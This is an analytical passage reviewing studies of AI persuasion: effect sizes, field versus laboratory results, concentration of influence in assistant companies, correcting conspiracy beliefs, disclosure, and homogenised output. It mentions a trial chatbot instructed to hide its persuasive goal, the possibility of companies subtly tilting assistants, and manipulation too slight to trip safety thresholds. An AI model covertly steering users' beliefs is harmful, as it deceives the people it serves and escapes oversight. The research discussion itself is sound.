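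The immediate effect also depends on the issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues because chatbots had done well on them before. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) covered two of the most divisive issues in the United States, immigration and the role of teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 moved attitudes on these by only 2.5 to 4 points. If the effect were 3 points, the campaign in the example would move voters by an average of 0.0024 points.

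Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage of about 3 points. Sample size probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Argyle and colleagues' experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. On divisive issues, people may already have heard most of what a chatbot could add in a longer exchange.

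There is little field evidence about AI persuasion. For elections, the closest is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which reports experiments during national campaigns in three countries. Conversations with AI changed voters' attitudes, and some of the effect lasted more than a month. Elections are a hard test of persuasion because voters constantly hear about the candidates, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study.

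Older research on stories suggests that their effects can be much smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.11 in the field, though the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The laboratory and field experiments used different stories, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. If AI's persuasive effects shrank by the same proportion, a 10-point effect in a trial would become about 3.5 points in ordinary life.

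Everyday use of assistants could be an exception, because people bring their own questions and nobody has to recruit them. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment came fairly close to this, since participants discussed their own conflicts. But they were paid to have one conversation with a chatbot instructed to take their side, so the experiment cannot show what months of ordinary use would do.

### A few firms or many actors?

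One view is that AI influence will be concentrated in the companies that run the most popular assistants. These companies already have an audience, which a campaign would have to win, and they control post-training, which can matter more for persuasion than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with privileged access to such methods could gain a large advantage in shaping public opinion. A slight bias in an assistant's answers would also be hard to notice, and the label that European law requires would probably do little to counter it.

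The main weakness of this view is that a company able to influence people may not do so. The experiments provide no evidence on whether any company tilts its assistant on purpose. Rival assistants could also lean in different directions, and if users caught a company manipulating them, many could leave.

The opposite view is that cheap post-training will make persuasive AI available to almost anyone. Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* that "very small, widely-available models" can match massive proprietary systems. The small model in the conversation study did so only when a reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, chose its replies. But the researchers consider that result a lower limit, because the replies the reward model chose from were all written with the same prompt and so varied less. Small models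 have also learned to write popular jokes and competent opening chapters, though the judges were mostly AI models.

Cheap training makes persuasive AI systems more common much faster than it brings them audiences. If persuasion is limited mainly by people's willingness to engage, a thousand new persuasive systems will mostly compete for the same few listeners, and many will argue against each other. The companies with popular assistants therefore seem likely to have more total influence, at least on questions that people bring to an assistant anyway.

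Small actors could still do serious harm to particular groups, and skill in all three areas might matter most in these cases. Someone with no audience could use jokes and stories to attract one, then use arguments to persuade it. Safety tests could also miss the influence of a widely used assistant. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation requires a substantial change in beliefs, and an assistant that moves each user by 1 point might never reach it.

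### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can do good. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for weeks. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that such conversations work about as well when people think they are talking to a person, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

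According to Gallegos and colleagues, participants in the conspiracy experiments described the AI's messages as logical and based on evidence. Chatbots persuade people about politics in the same way, but the prompts that made them produce the most factual claims also made them less accurate. A chatbot that corrects false beliefs therefore needs checking as much as one that argues for a policy.

Stories may be better suited to reducing prejudice. Rahmani and colleagues found suggestive evidence that they are especially good at this, for instance when the prejudice is against migrants or people with HIV. Governments and charities have paid for radio and television dramas with such aims in Rwanda, Nigeria and elsewhere. AI could make scripts much cheaper to write and adapt to local languages, though somebody still has to produce and broadcast them.

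Changing people's opinions may do little to improve relations between opponents. Participants in Argyle and colleagues' study moved towards the other side's position, but this did not consistently make them more willing to see opposing views as reasonable and deserving of respect.

Disclosure creates a dilemma for these uses. Telling people about a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved the effect of a political campaign. It might do the same to a vaccination campaign, and could make people resent the health service behind it. But the chatbot in the political trial had instructions to hide its goal. A health service does not need to give such instructions, so disclosure might do less damage.

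### Many people, similar models

AI can also influence people when many of them ask similar models for ideas. More capable models tend to give less varied answers. In the Cards Against Humanity experiment, five companies' models agreed with each other about what was funny more often than with the human players. If millions of people use such models to write stories, speeches and jokes, their work could become more alike, even if each piece is better than what its author would have written alone.

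Competition between AI assistants does less to correct their influence than competition between political campaigns does, because opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out, while assistants with the same habits push everyone the same way. This can happen without anyone intending it, so disclosing a chatbot's purpose would not help either. But less variety in models' answers does not necessarily mean less variety in what people write. A novelist may reject the first five plots an assistant suggests and use the sixth as a starting point for something quite different.
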